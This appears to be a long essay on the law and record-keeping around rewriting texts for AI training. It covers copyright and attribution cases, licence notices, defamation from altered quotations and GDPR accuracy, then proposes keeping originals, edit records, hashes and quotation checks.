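Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) criticises the court's handling of merger, the doctrine that copyright doesn't protect wording when an idea can be expressed in only a few ways. Merger could matter a great deal for plain factual sentences, such as one giving the size of a strike. Unlike generative AI, ROSS's system produced no new text and only returned passages from opinions. The court stressed this difference, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling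 May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*, but copyright lawyers expected litigants in the generative AI cases to test its reasoning almost immediately.

Two trial judges in California ruled for developers of language models in June 2025, though neither ruling binds other judges. EconoTimes' *U.S. Courts Limited AI Training Fair-Use Rulings to Case Records* emphasises that both rulings were closely tied to the facts of their cases. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, Judge William Alsup held that training on books was fair use but that keeping pirated copies in a central library was not. Anthropic later agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle the piracy claims. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta because the authors had too little evidence of harm to the market for their books, and he suggested that better evidence could win other cases. Law360's *Meta AI Order Offers Novel Question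 For 9th Circ., Authors Say* reports that the 13 authors have since asked him for permission to appeal.

The largest dispute was still undecided in November 2026. *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight* (Hendrix, 2026) describes a group of about a dozen suits in New York, including those of the Authors Guild and *The New York Times*. OpenAI and Microsoft argue that their models learn from works without reproducing them. The publishers say the training is unlicensed copying that produces competing products. In September, the parties asked Judge Sidney Stein to rule without a trial, and on 6 November he accepted 56 briefs from outsiders. *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the publishers assert rights in 10.8 million works.

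Music publishers are suing Anthropic over 499 song lyrics. PayAuthors' *Anthropic tells Judge Lee the Ninth Circuit's Doe v. GitHub ruling supports* (2026) summarises Anthropic's position that a court must judge training separately from output, and that lyrics were a tiny fraction of the public web text it used. Law360 reports that Judge Eumi Lee seemed open to a fair use defence at a hearing on 21 October (*Anthropic's Lyric 'Mash Up' May Be Fair Use, Judge Says*), but called Anthropic's arguments "slippery" at a later hearing (*'I Can't Get An Answer'*).

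None of these rulings concerns articles that a language model rewrote for training. If a court separated training from output, as Anthropic asks, it could also treat rewriting as a separate use, which might not help developers. A clearer version of an article looks a lot like a revised edition, which the statute reserves to the copyright owner. In *Warhol v. Goldsmith* (2023), the Supreme Court held that adding new expression is not enough by itself to make a use transformative. The developer could answer that the new version is for training a machine, that no one will read it instead of the article, and that it makes the model less likely to reproduce the historian's sentences. That answer is much weaker if the developer publishes the rewritten corpus, because people could then read the rewrite instead of the article.

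### Removing the author's name

Section 1202 of the US copyright statute, added by the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998, protects copyright management information, which includes the title, author's name, copyright notice and terms of use that accompany a copy of a work. It forbids intentionally removing or altering this information without permission. It also forbids distributing a work while knowing that someone has removed the information. In either case, the person must know, or have reason to know, that the removal will help or conceal an infringement. Damages run from $2,500 to $25,000 for each violation, so the total could be ruinous for a developer with millions of articles.

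The main question in *Doe v. GitHub* was whether this ban covers altered copies. The plaintiffs were programmers who had published code on GitHub under open-source licences, many of which require anyone who copies the code to include the author's name and the licence. They alleged that the coding assistants Copilot and Codex sometimes reproduced their code without either. They relied only on section 1202. EFF, a digital rights group that sided with GitHub, pointed out that the plaintiffs had not claimed that the output infringed their copyright.

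The trial judge dismissed the section 1202 claim and sent the Ninth Circuit the question of whether the section has an "identicality" requirement, meaning it applies only when the copy without the author's name is otherwise identical to the original. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Doe 1 v. Github* reproduces the question. In a brief for the programmers, STM, an association of scientific publishers, argued that such a requirement conflicts with the statute's wording and purpose, and that written works are especially vulnerable to alteration. Under a strict rule, a developer could escape the ban by changing a few words.

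The Ninth Circuit ruled for GitHub on 16 September 2026. In *Doe v. GitHub, Inc*, Judge Miller (2026) reasoned that section 1202 covers removing information from a copy of an existing work, and that Copilot instead creates "new works that never contained that information". A plaintiff needs facts showing that someone removed or altered the information, not just that a "similar or derivative work" lacks it (quoted in CCIA's *Doe v. Github*, 2026). CCIA, a technology industry group that filed a brief on GitHub's side, acknowledges that under the opinion similarity can still be circumstantial evidence of a removal, so an altered copy is not automatically safe from a claim.

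Under the ruling, the section requires less than some lawyers had thought. Six months earlier, *Beyond Infringement* (Bersh, 2026) had described the section as requiring anyone who copies a work to copy its management information too.

Miller and the other judges held that the programmers had forfeited their "input" theory of liability, which concerns training rather than output. The court therefore did not decide the question that matters most for rewritten training text.

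For the historian's article, the answer may depend on when her name disappears. If a program deletes the line with her name from the downloaded page before passing the text to the rewriter, it has removed the information from a copy of an existing work. If the rewriter receives the whole page and omits her name, the developer can argue that the new version never contained it, even though the resulting corpus is the same. She would also have to show that the developer had reason to know the deletion would help or conceal an infringement. That is easier if the developer rewrote the article to hide its use than if it deleted her name while clearing away menus and footers.

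Trial courts have split on similar claims. In late 2024, Judge Jed Rakoff let the news site The Intercept proceed with a claim that OpenAI had stripped authors' names from articles when it built its training sets. In 2025, Judge Chhabria rejected a similar claim against Meta because he had already held that the training was fair use, so there was no infringement for the removal to conceal. More recently, a California judge dismissed an artist's claim that Meta removed such information from art used in training, but let the artist try again, according to Law360's *Meta Staves Off 3D Artist's AI Training Suit, For Now*. The day after the GitHub ruling, Anthropic cited it against the music publishers' section 1202 claim, which PayAuthors listed as undecided in October.

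Keeping the historian's name on the rewritten article could also violate section 1202, which forbids providing false copyright management information. Her name is accurate for the source text but misleading for sentences she never wrote. The developer would be liable only if it knew the information was false and intended it to help or conceal an infringement. A developer who kept her name to credit her would probably lack that intent.

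### The editor's rule in open licences

Many authors let anyone reuse their work on certain conditions. Under Creative Commons Attribution 4.0, one of the most common licences, people who share the work must credit the author, link to the original where practicable and "indicate if You modified the Licensed Material". They must also keep any notice of earlier changes, so if two developers rewrite a page in turn, the second has to pass on the first one's notice.

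This resembles the documentary editors' rule that a change should be declared and recoverable, but requires less. Anyone sharing the text must disclose that it was changed, but not which words were changed, and a reader can recover the original only if the link still works. Version 3.0 of the licence required a notice only for adaptations, while version 4.0 requires one for any modification, even changing "not" to "only" in one sentence.

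Software licences have similar rules. *Jacobsen v. Katzer* (2008) concerned open-source software for controlling model railways. The licence required people who distributed changed files to state how and when they had changed them. A company distributed files without these notices or the authors' names. The Federal Circuit, a US appeals court, held that the requirements were conditions of the copyright licence, so ignoring them could be copyright infringement and not merely a breach of contract. The programmers in *Doe v. GitHub* also have two contract claims, which were not part of the appeal in that case.

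The Creative Commons duty begins only when someone shares the material, which the licence defines as providing it to the public in a way that needs copyright permission. If the historian's article has this licence, a developer may copy it, rewrite it and train on the result without any notice, as long as the corpus stays private. Even the NoDerivatives version allows private adaptations and forbids only sharing them. The NonCommercial version is stricter here because its limit also applies to private copies, so a company training a commercial model might breach it by downloading the page.

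Anyone who publishes a rewritten dataset containing pages under the licence must credit their authors and disclose the changes, unless fair use or another exception makes permission unnecessary. The licence allows any method that is reasonable for the medium, so columns for the author, web address and rewriting model would probably be enough. A general statement that a model rewrote every page would disclose the changes but would not credit the authors.

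A model's answers can also count as sharing. If the model gives users several paragraphs of the rewritten article, it is providing modified material to the public, and the answer should include the credit and the notice. A fact or a three-word quotation wouldn't normally need copyright permission, so the licence wouldn't normally require a notice for an answer that repeats only the mill owner's "wicked folly", even though it requires one for the article that contains it. Someone who breaks the conditions loses the licence automatically, but gets it back by correcting the breach within 30 days of discovering it.

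### Altered work under the author's name

Outside the United States, authors usually have moral rights, which they keep even after selling their copyright. Article 6bis of the Berne Convention, the main international copyright treaty, gives authors the right to claim authorship and to object to a distortion or other change that would harm their honour or reputation. The United States joined the convention in 1989, but its copyright statute gives such rights only for some works of visual art, so an American historian can't sue under it merely because someone distorted her article.

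In the UK, the Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988 lets an author object to derogatory treatment, such as an addition, deletion or alteration that distorts the work or harms the author's reputation. The right applies when someone publishes the altered work commercially or communicates it to the public, so an unpublished rewrite doesn't infringe it. Giving a model's users the rewritten article under the historian's name might infringe it if the misquotations made her look careless. The Act has an exception for articles written for magazines, but it covers later use elsewhere only if that use doesn't modify the published version.

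The Act also gives people a right not to have a work falsely attributed to them. The singer Dorothy Squires relied on an earlier version of this right in *Moore v News of the World* (1972). A journalist interviewed her and wrote a first-person article, which the newspaper presented as her own work. She denied using many of the words, and the Court of Appeal upheld a jury's award for false attribution as well as for libel.

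This right may apply even to a private corpus. A business can infringe it merely by possessing a copy of a work with a false attribution, if it knows or has reason to believe that the attribution is false. A British developer who stores a heavily rewritten article under the historian's name, knowing that a model wrote most of the sentences, could therefore infringe the right. The developer would reply that the historian did write the underlying article. No court appears to have applied the rule to training data. The right would not help the people the historian quotes, because a phrase such as "a serious mistake" is too short to be a literary work. It also ends 20 years after a person's death, so it would have expired for a mill owner of 1911.

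#### *Gilliam* and *Dastar*

American authors once had a promising substitute in trademark law. In *Gilliam v. ABC* (1976), Monty Python sued the television network ABC for cutting about a quarter of their programmes to make room for commercials and remove material it thought offensive. The federal appeals court in New York ordered the lower court to stop broadcasts of the edited version. The judges thought the cuts probably infringed the copyright in the scripts, since the group had never permitted them. They also relied on the Lanham Act, which forbids misrepresenting the origin of goods and services, because broadcasting a mutilated version under the group's name credited the group with something it had not made.

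Judge Murray Gurfein thought a clear notice of ABC's editing would satisfy the Lanham Act, but the majority doubted that a few words would be enough, partly because viewers couldn't compare the cut version with the complete one. Documentary editors give much the same reason for keeping originals accessible.

*Dastar v. Twentieth Century Fox* (2003) considerably weakened the trademark argument. A company had edited an out-of-copyright television series about the Second World War and sold it as its own production. The Supreme Court held that the "origin" of goods in the Lanham Act means the maker of the physical product, not the author of the ideas or words in it. The Court feared that a broader reading would turn trademark law into a kind of permanent copyright.

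Lawyers can still argue that part of *Gilliam* survives *Dastar*, because *Dastar* concerned a missing credit, whereas Monty Python objected to a credit on a distorted work. The historian would still have a difficult case. The developer doesn't offer an unpublished rewrite to customers, so it misleads none of them. If the model later gave users the altered article under her name, she could claim that the company misrepresented her as its author, but she would first have to overcome *Dastar*. *Dastar* doesn't affect *Gilliam*'s copyright reasoning, so a magazine that licenses an archive for training could forbid rewriting in the contract and sue for infringement if the developer did it anyway.

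### When a changed quotation is false

Defamation law protects the reputations of living people against false statements. The leading American case on altered quotations is *Masson v. New Yorker* (1991). The journalist Janet Malcolm had recorded more than 40 hours of interviews with the psychoanalyst Jeffrey Masson for an article in *The New Yorker*. Masson sued over several quotations that did not match the tapes.

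In *Masson v. New Yorker Magazine*, the plaintiff argued that a quotation is false if the writer changes anything beyond grammar and syntax. The Supreme Court rejected this rule as too strict, because even careful interviewers reconstruct speech. It also rejected the lower court's much looser rule, which let writers put words in quotation marks if they were a rational interpretation of what the speaker had said. In the Court's view, readers normally take quotation marks to mean that the words are the speaker's own. A deliberate change makes a quotation false for the purposes of libel only if it materially changes the meaning.

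Two of the disputed passages show where the line falls. The article had Masson explain that he had chosen a new middle name because "it sounded better". On tape, he had said that he just liked it. The Court found no material difference. The article also had him say that senior analysts had treated him as "an intellectual gigolo", whom they enjoyed in private but wouldn't take out in public. The nearest passage on the tapes was that they considered him "a private asset but a public liability" and much too junior for them to be seen with. The Court thought a jury could find that difference material. (A jury eventually ruled for Malcolm.)

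Changing "We paid what little we could" to "We paid as little as we could" alters only a couple of words, but it turns an excuse into an admission of meanness and could easily be material under *Masson*. The Court also recognised that a false quotation can do extra damage because it makes a person appear to condemn himself. "A serious mistake" is a closer case, because it changes the mill owner's tone considerably but makes him sound more reasonable. Defamation law also doesn't protect the dead in the US or England.

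A defamation claim also needs publication, meaning that at least one other person received the statement. The manager therefore has no realistic claim while the altered quotation sits in a corpus that nobody reads, but could have one once a model repeats it to a user.

A misquoted person who sues for defamation would still have to prove fault. Public figures, such as Masson, must show that the publisher knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded the truth. A private person usually has to show only negligence. It is unclear how either test applies when a program made the change and no employee saw it. A developer who knew that its rewriter often reworded quotations, and didn't run a simple check for this, would be more exposed to liability than one who had no warning.

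The clearest ruling on a chatbot so far is *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025). ChatGPT had falsely told a journalist that the radio host Mark Walters was being sued for embezzlement. A Georgia trial judge ruled for OpenAI because the journalist had not believed the answer, OpenAI had warned users about errors, and Walters had shown neither fault nor damage. A plausible misquotation could be a stronger case on the question of belief, because a user can look up whether a lawsuit exists but may have no way to check a quotation from an interview. The developer can reduce the risk by having the model paraphrase without quotation marks, so that the words are not presented as exact, but a paraphrase that reversed the speaker's meaning could still be defamatory.

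### The European duty of accuracy

European data protection law can apply much earlier, because it doesn't depend on publication. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) regulates storing or altering any information about an identifiable living person. The manager's quotation is personal data when the developer downloads it, and rewriting it is a regulated alteration. The regulation doesn't protect the mill owner either, because it doesn't cover the dead.

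Article 5 of the GDPR requires whoever controls personal data to keep the data accurate and to take every reasonable step to erase or correct anything inaccurate for the purposes for which it is held. Article 16 lets people demand the correction of inaccurate data about them.

A developer could rely on the words about purposes and argue that, if the corpus exists to teach a model English, it doesn't matter whether the manager said "what little" or "as little". The Court of Justice of the European Union also judged accuracy by purpose in *Nowak* (2017), a case about examination scripts. It held that a candidate's wrong answer is not inaccurate data, because the script is supposed to show what the candidate knew. But the Court added that the data would be inaccurate if someone mixed up the scripts and attributed another candidate's answers to him. By analogy, a remark that the rewriter gave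 the manager is inaccurate data about him, even though a foolish remark he really made would be accurate.

The argument about purposes is weaker when the model answers questions about real people. In a 2024 report on ChatGPT, a task force of European data protection authorities accepted that the purpose of training is not necessarily to provide accurate information, but noted that users are likely to take the answers as factual. It considered warning users about possible errors useful, but not enough to satisfy the duty of accuracy.

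If the manager discovered the altered quotation in a model's answer, he could ask the developer to correct it. Restoring his words in the corpus would not change the trained model, and Article 5's phrase "every reasonable step" leaves open whether the developer must retrain the model or can just block the answer. Article 5 also requires the developer to show that it complies. A developer who had deleted the source text could check the quotation only against the magazine's website, if the article was still there.

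## Keeping originals and edit records for a training corpus

Documentary editors may leave a change unmarked on the page if they declare its category and readers can still recover the original. A developer can meet both conditions by storing the originals and a record of the edits, but has to start before a program overwrites any text, because nobody can tell from the new version alone which words it replaced. *From Transcriptions to Editorial Texts*, a chapter of the documentary editors' handbook, recommends recording each correction, who made it and when, starting as soon as the transcriptions enter the editorial process.

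### Recording corrections to a scanned page

Guo and Wei (2026), in *From OCR to Analysis*, propose a format for correcting scanned historical texts without ever changing the raw scan text. Each correction is a separate record, a span edit, which gives a position in the raw text and the words to put there. Their example corrects "Madifon" to "Madison". (Early printers used a long s that scanning software easily mistakes for an f.) The main fields are:

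| Field | Entry | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Document and page | doc_017, page 3 | Locates the page |
| Start and end | 1284 and 1291 | Locate the word in the raw text |
| Original text | Madifon | Confirms the position |
| New text | Madison | Supplies the correction |
| Type of edit | Substitution | Separates corrections from, say, modernised spellings |
| Source | Model | Shows whether a rule, a model or a person proposed the edit |
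| Confidence | 0.74 | Ranks edits from the same tool |
| Review status | Unreviewed | Shows whether a person has approved the edit |

The end position is that of the first character after the word, so 1291 − 1284 gives 7, the length of "Madifon". Before using the edit, a program checks that the raw text has "Madifon" at that position. If it doesn't, either someone has changed the raw text or the record belongs to another document.

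Positions always refer to the raw text, however many edits a document has. In the mill owner's draft, "The strike begun to-day is a wicked foly", "to-day" starts at position 17 and "foly" at 36, counting from zero. If a program changed "to-day" to "today" and then looked for "foly" in the result, it would find the word at 35, and the second record would point to the wrong place in the raw text. With thousands of edits, such errors would accumulate.

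A program builds a readable version in four steps:

1. It selects edits under a trust policy, such as "confidence of at least 0.70" or "approved by a person".
2. It sorts them by position.
3. It looks for edits that overlap and settles each conflict by a fixed rule, such as preferring a person's edit to a model's.
4. It copies the raw text, substituting the new words at the selected positions.

A historian could use the edit records to accept corrections of errors but reject modernised spellings, which would give "The strike begun to-day is a wicked folly". The same records would let a developer accept both kinds of edit.

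The format can't record a pure insertion, because the end position must be greater than the start. To add a missing word, an editor has to replace existing text, for example a space with a space and the word.

Guo and Wei tested how much the choice of edits matters by running the same name-finding program on several versions of a set of historical texts:

| Version | Mentions of names | Different names | Names that differ from the raw version |
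|---|---|---|---|
| Raw scan text | 1,184 | 512 | – |
| All corrections | 1,342 | 566 | 176 |
| Confidence of at least 0.70 | 1,287 | 548 | 121 |
| Approved by a person | 1,219 | 523 | 74 |

The corrections added 158 mentions in total, but the approved ones added only 35. A historian who counts names in the fully corrected text therefore relies heavily on edits that nobody has checked.

The pilot doesn't show which version is most accurate, because it counts a name as different even if the correction was right, as with "Madison". The raw text would look best by this measure. Guo and Wei also link 68% of the changed names to unreviewed edits, but about 90% of all edits were unreviewed, so this doesn't suggest that reviewing helped. The type of edit was more informative. Names near an edit that split or joined words were 3.3 times as likely to change as other names. The corpus was small, and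 Guo and Wei don't give the number of documents.

### When a model rewrites the whole document

Span edits work badly when a model writes a new text. One sentence of the Duluth caption describes the positions of the three victims' bodies. The corresponding sentence in the rewrite that Maini and colleagues print is "It showed some people hanging from trees." A program that compares the two word by word would find one word in common:

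| Caption | Rewrite |
|---|---|
| Two of the Black victims are still | It showed some people |
| hanging | hanging |
| while the third is on the ground | from trees |

These edits would rebuild either sentence exactly, but they don't describe what the model did. They pair the phrase about the man on the ground with "from trees", as if one corrected the other. Guo and Wei store each large rearranged passage as a single replacement to avoid meaningless small edits. For a fully rewritten document, that means one record with the old text in one field and the new text in another. The record preserves both versions but doesn't show how or why the text changed.

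A developer can avoid the problem by limiting what the model may do. *RePro* discusses two such methods, ProX and RefineX, in which a model chooses from a fixed set of operations, such as deleting a line, and leaves the rest of the page unchanged. A program could easily store these operations as span edits. In *RePro*'s test with 2.8-billion-parameter models, adding pages edited by ProX raised the average score by 0.8% over good original pages alone. Adding ReWire's freely rewritten pages raised it by 0.7%, and adding *RePro*'s own rewrites raised it by up to 3.7%. In this test, restricting the model gave a smaller gain than *RePro*'s best result, but about the same gain as ReWire.

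A developer who does want free rewriting needs a record of the whole operation. For the Duluth page, it could look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Source identifier | The page's web address and its document number in FineWeb-Edu |
| Source hash | A fingerprint of the exact text that the model received |
| Date | The day the program rewrote the page |
| Rewriter | Llama-3.1-8B, with the exact version and settings |
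| Prompt | The full text of the parent-and-child prompt |
| Output hash | A fingerprint of the finished conversation |
| Faithfulness result for the sentence | Kept: hanging. Missing: the number of victims, that they were Black, the man on the ground. Added: trees |
| Protected passages | "Two of the Black victims", "third", "on the ground": all missing |

A hash is a short string that a program computes from a text. Changing a single letter gives a different hash, so anyone who finds a copy of the caption can check whether it is the version the model received. But nobody can reconstruct the text from the hash, so the developer still has to keep the original.

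The hash must come from the text before any cleaning. Lowry-Duda, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2026) point out in *Institutional Books — Enriched Text* that a computer can store "é" either as one character or as an "e" followed by a separate accent. The two look identical on screen but have different hashes. Converting one to the other would also shift the position of every later span edit.

The prompt needs its own field because it varied from page to page. If another program later paraphrases the conversation, the paraphrase's record can list the conversation's hash as its source. An auditor can follow these hashes back to the caption.

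The faithfulness field is more useful as a list of points than as a score, because an average score can be high even when the rewrite reverses a meaning. The list should include anything the rewrite added, which *RePro*'s test of key points leaves out, and name the program or person that judged the rewrite.

Protected passages are names, dates, numbers and quotations that a program lists before the rewriting and looks for afterwards. This check doesn't require understanding the text. It would have found that the Duluth sentence lost all three of its listed phrases, and the developer could then have sent the page to a reviewer or trained on the original caption as well. It wouldn't have detected the trees, because it looks only for the listed passages.

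### A rule for quotations

Quotations need stricter treatment than other protected passages. A developer could adopt a simple rule: a rewrite either copies quoted words exactly or gives them as a marked paraphrase without quotation marks. A program could apply it as follows:

1. Find every quotation in the source, store its words and speaker, and put a placeholder such as QUOTE-1 in its place.
2. Have the model rewrite the rest of the page, keeping each placeholder with the same speaker.
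3. Put the original words back.
4. Compare every quotation in the finished text with the stored list, and reject the rewrite if any has no exact match.

If Q(x) is the set of pairs of speaker and words in the source, and Q(y) is the same for the rewrite, the last step requires that

Q(y) ⊆ Q(x)

Every quotation in the rewrite must already be a quotation in the source, from the same person. "A serious mistake" would fail because the mill owner's only quotation is "a wicked folly". The program has to search only the list of quotations, because a search of the whole page would accept "badly advised" as the mill owner's words when the phrase was the reporter's.

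A shortened quotation also fails, because a cut can reverse the meaning. Reed's faulty version of Washington's apology, "I can not say that I am sorry for it", contains the words "I am sorry for it". A developer who wants to allow cuts could send them to a reviewer.

Harmless differences, such as curly and straight quotation marks, shouldn't cause a rejection. Lowry-Duda and colleagues handle a similar problem with a method that would also work here. They make a simplified copy of each text, with uniform quotation marks and spaces, and use it only for comparisons, never storing it.

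Sometimes a developer won't want to keep a speaker's exact words, for example when a page for children quotes a racist speech. The rewrite can then describe what the speaker said, followed by "[paraphrase]", and the developer can keep the original words in a record outside the text.

The hardest part is finding the quotations. Some older newspapers repeat the opening quotation mark on every line, and many books set long quotations as indented blocks without quotation marks. A program can also attribute a quotation to the wrong speaker, and the check will then treat that attribution as correct. If the scan has garbled a quotation, copying it exactly would preserve the errors, so the developer should repair it with a span edit first.

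SafeWeb uses speaker labels instead of quotation marks for dialogue that the model invented. A label like "Parent" is harmless, but any text after a real person's name should also count as a quotation.

### Harvard's two versions of the same books

Some datasets already let users go back to the unaltered text. In *Institutional Books 1.0*, Cargnelutti, Brobston and colleagues (2025) released the scanned text of 983,004 public-domain volumes from Harvard Library, about 242 billion tokens. They also cleaned 859,999 volumes in the five most common languages, rejoining broken paragraphs and removing page numbers and running heads where they could.

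Cargnelutti and colleagues published the original text beside the cleaned version, even though the cleaning removed just under 1% of the characters. They considered the process "minimally but partially destructive" and wanted users to choose between the two. This was a sensible precaution, because the program that sorted lines into types such as headings and page numbers had been right only 71% of the time in a test. They held back the page images at first, though they offered to share them with researchers. The original text was also produced by a scanning program, so users need the images to check it against the page.

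In the 2026 version, Lowry-Duda and colleagues mostly add tags to the text instead of cutting it. The tags give the language of each paragraph and show whether it also appears elsewhere in the collection. A user who wants only English prose can filter by the tags, and another user can keep everything. Lowry-Duda and colleagues deliberately left individual scanning errors uncorrected, but they did remove several kinds of material and reported the totals:

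| Category | Amount removed |
|---|---|
| Hyphens at the ends of lines | 2.3 billion |
| Page numbers | 434 million |
| Lines of running headers and footers | 273 million |
| Duplicate pages | 2 million |

This closely resembles the editors' practice of declaring categories of silent change, but it also shows why a declaration isn't enough without the originals. The program treated short lines of digits near the top or bottom of a page as page numbers. *The American ready reckoner* is full of multiplication tables, and the scan put each number on its own line, so the program removed an average of 8.7 "page numbers" per page. A reader told that page numbers had been removed would hardly expect parts of the multiplication tables to be missing. Anyone who needs the tables can get them from the 2025 release.

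Line-end hyphens are a familiar problem for documentary editors. When a line ends in "mother-in-", the hyphen belongs to the word, but when it ends in "informa-", the printer added it. Editors who follow the Modern Language Association's standards list the ambiguous cases. Lowry-Duda and colleagues' program chose the most likely reading from letter patterns in the book and its language, and removed about 89% of the hyphens.

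It could also have listed every removal, so declaring a category is convenient for this collection but not technically necessary. At 20 bytes each, 2.3 billion records would take up 46 gigabytes, about 4% of the space the books' text needs at five bytes a token.

Mistakes in the collection can reach the models trained on it. TypewriterLM, a model of pre-1913 English, gets 97.7% of its training tokens from these books.

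### The cost of a second copy

A token takes up about five bytes on average. OpenMined's *AI’s data scarcity problem can be solved through existing techniques* uses a similar ratio to estimate the size of the training data for Qwen2.5, one of Alibaba's models:

18 trillion tokens × 5 bytes = 90 terabytes

If the developer had rewritten every document once at about the same length, keeping the originals would add roughly another 90 terabytes. Five 20-terabyte hard drives could hold that, and ten could hold it with a backup. OpenMined estimates that the Internet Archive's Wayback Machine, which stores old versions of web pages, holds about 100,000 terabytes.

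In practice, the extra copy would usually be smaller. A developer who trains on both the originals and the rewrites already has the originals, and one original is enough for any number of rewrites.

Storing the originals also takes few resources compared with rewriting them. *RePro* reports 2,095 hours of processor time for rephrasing 72 billion tokens with WRAP's method. The originals would take up 360 gigabytes and fit on one ordinary drive.

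Edit records should be compact because many documents are short. FinePhrase has 1.35 billion documents averaging 360 tokens, or about 1,800 bytes each, so a 1,000-byte record for each would increase the total size by more than half. But most of the record is the same for millions of documents. If the developer stores each prompt and model description once and refers to it by number, 200 bytes per record may be enough, for a total of 0.27 terabytes.

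For web pages, a developer might store a pointer to a public archive instead of the text. The clutter removed from the Gallipoli page included the label CC-MAIN-2015-40, which identifies the crawl in which the non-profit Common Crawl collected the page. A pointer takes up almost no space, but it stops working if the archive removes the page.

### Secret, infringing and private originals

Developers such as xAI regard their training data as trade secrets, but they could keep an archive sealed and still let others check later that it hasn't changed. A developer could hash every record, join the hashes in pairs, hash each pair, and repeat until only one hash is left, then publish that hash on the day training begins. If it later altered or deleted a record, the archive would no longer produce the published hash.

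This also lets an auditor check one record without seeing the others. In an archive of a billion records, the auditor needs the record and about 30 hashes to confirm that it was there from the start, since 2³⁰ is just over a billion. The developer should add a random string to each record before hashing it, so that outsiders can't work out short texts by hashing guesses. The method can't show that the records were true or complete when the developer sealed them.

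An independent library could hold a second copy of the sealed archive. Otherwise only the company would have its source texts, as only Reed had Washington's letters.

Keeping originals can also be unlawful. The judge in *Bartz v. Anthropic* rejected fair use for a permanent library of pirated books, and a need for audits would be a weak justification for keeping such a library. European data protection law forbids keeping personal data in identifiable form for longer than the purpose requires. In these cases, the developer should delete the text but keep a short entry with an identifier, the date, the reason and a list of the rewrites made from it. If the reason was privacy, the developer should normally delete the rewrites too.

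### Reviewing a sample

No developer can have people read every rewrite. Reading FinePhrase's 1.35 billion documents at five minutes each would take about 56,000 working years. Documentary editors face a smaller version of this problem. *Publishing the Edition*, another chapter of the editors' handbook, describes how the Modern Language Association's inspectors read an edition's statement of method and compare a representative sample of its texts with the sources.

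An auditor could do the same with a corpus. Suppose she draws 3,000 rewrites at random and finds no altered quotations. If a share p of all the rewrites contained one, the probability of this result would be (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰. It falls to 5% when p is about 0.001, so she can be fairly confident that the true share is no more than one in a thousand. Her review would take about six weeks.

In a corpus the size of FinePhrase, however, one in a thousand is still 1.35 million documents. A sample can show whether a rewriter is generally reliable, but not whether a particular document was rewritten correctly. Developers therefore also need automatic checks on every document, with people reviewing the ones that fail. The auditor should choose the sample after the developer has sealed the archive. Otherwise, the developer could alter the selected records first.

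She could also take extra samples from the riskiest documents, such as rewrites that contain quotations or have lost a protected date. In Guo and Wei's pilot, names near low-confidence edits were 2.7 times as likely to change as other names, and names outside the main body, such as in headers and footnotes, were 2.6 times as likely.

Declaring categories of edits reduces the work further, because nobody needs to review each repaired space. The handbook advises editors to warn readers about the details that a method hides and to list any documents they treated differently. Lowry-Duda and colleagues report that about 13,000 books had three or more supposed page numbers removed per page. With a list of those books, users would know where to distrust that category of edit.

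Almost everything in these records can stay outside the training text, where it has no effect on training. The exceptions are paraphrased quotations and any altered wording that the developer wants the model to recognise as altered, which need marks in the text. Those marks might make the model worse, as repeated identifiers did in Khalifa and colleagues' experiment. If one document in a hundred needed a ten-token note, a corpus with documents as short as FinePhrase's would grow by less than 0.03%.

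### What disclosure laws require

Neither the European Union nor California requires records this detailed. The EU's AI Act has required developers of new general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content since August 2025. Developers of models that were already on the market have until August 2027. The European Commission has been able to enforce the requirement with fines since 2 August 2026.

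California's AB 2013 took effect on 1 January 2026. It remains in force while xAI's appeal is pending.

| | Records described here | EU public summary | California's AB 2013 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the developer rewrote documents | For each document | Not as a separate question | A general statement of whether and why it modified the data |
| Which model did the rewriting | Exact version | Models used to generate synthetic data | Not required |
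| Which source each rewrite came from | Yes | Not required | Not required |
| The original wording | Kept, with exceptions | Not required | Not required |

California's law comes closer to covering the basic question of whether documents were rewritten, because a developer who rewrites documents has plainly modified its data. But the law requires only a high-level summary, and "we process text to improve its quality" might be enough. The EU form is more useful for identifying a possible rewriter.

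The AI Act also requires developers to keep technical documentation, which they don't have to publish but must give to the EU's AI Office on request. It must cover where the training data came from and how developers curated it, such as by cleaning and filtering. The AI Office could reasonably ask about rewriting as part of curation. But the Act doesn't require developers to link each rewrite to its source, so a developer could describe its methods accurately and still be unable to find the original of a particular page.

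Both public forms could be improved by requiring developers to report how many documents they rewrote and how many of the originals they still have. These figures would not expose anyone's data, and a developer with the records described here could get both from a database query.
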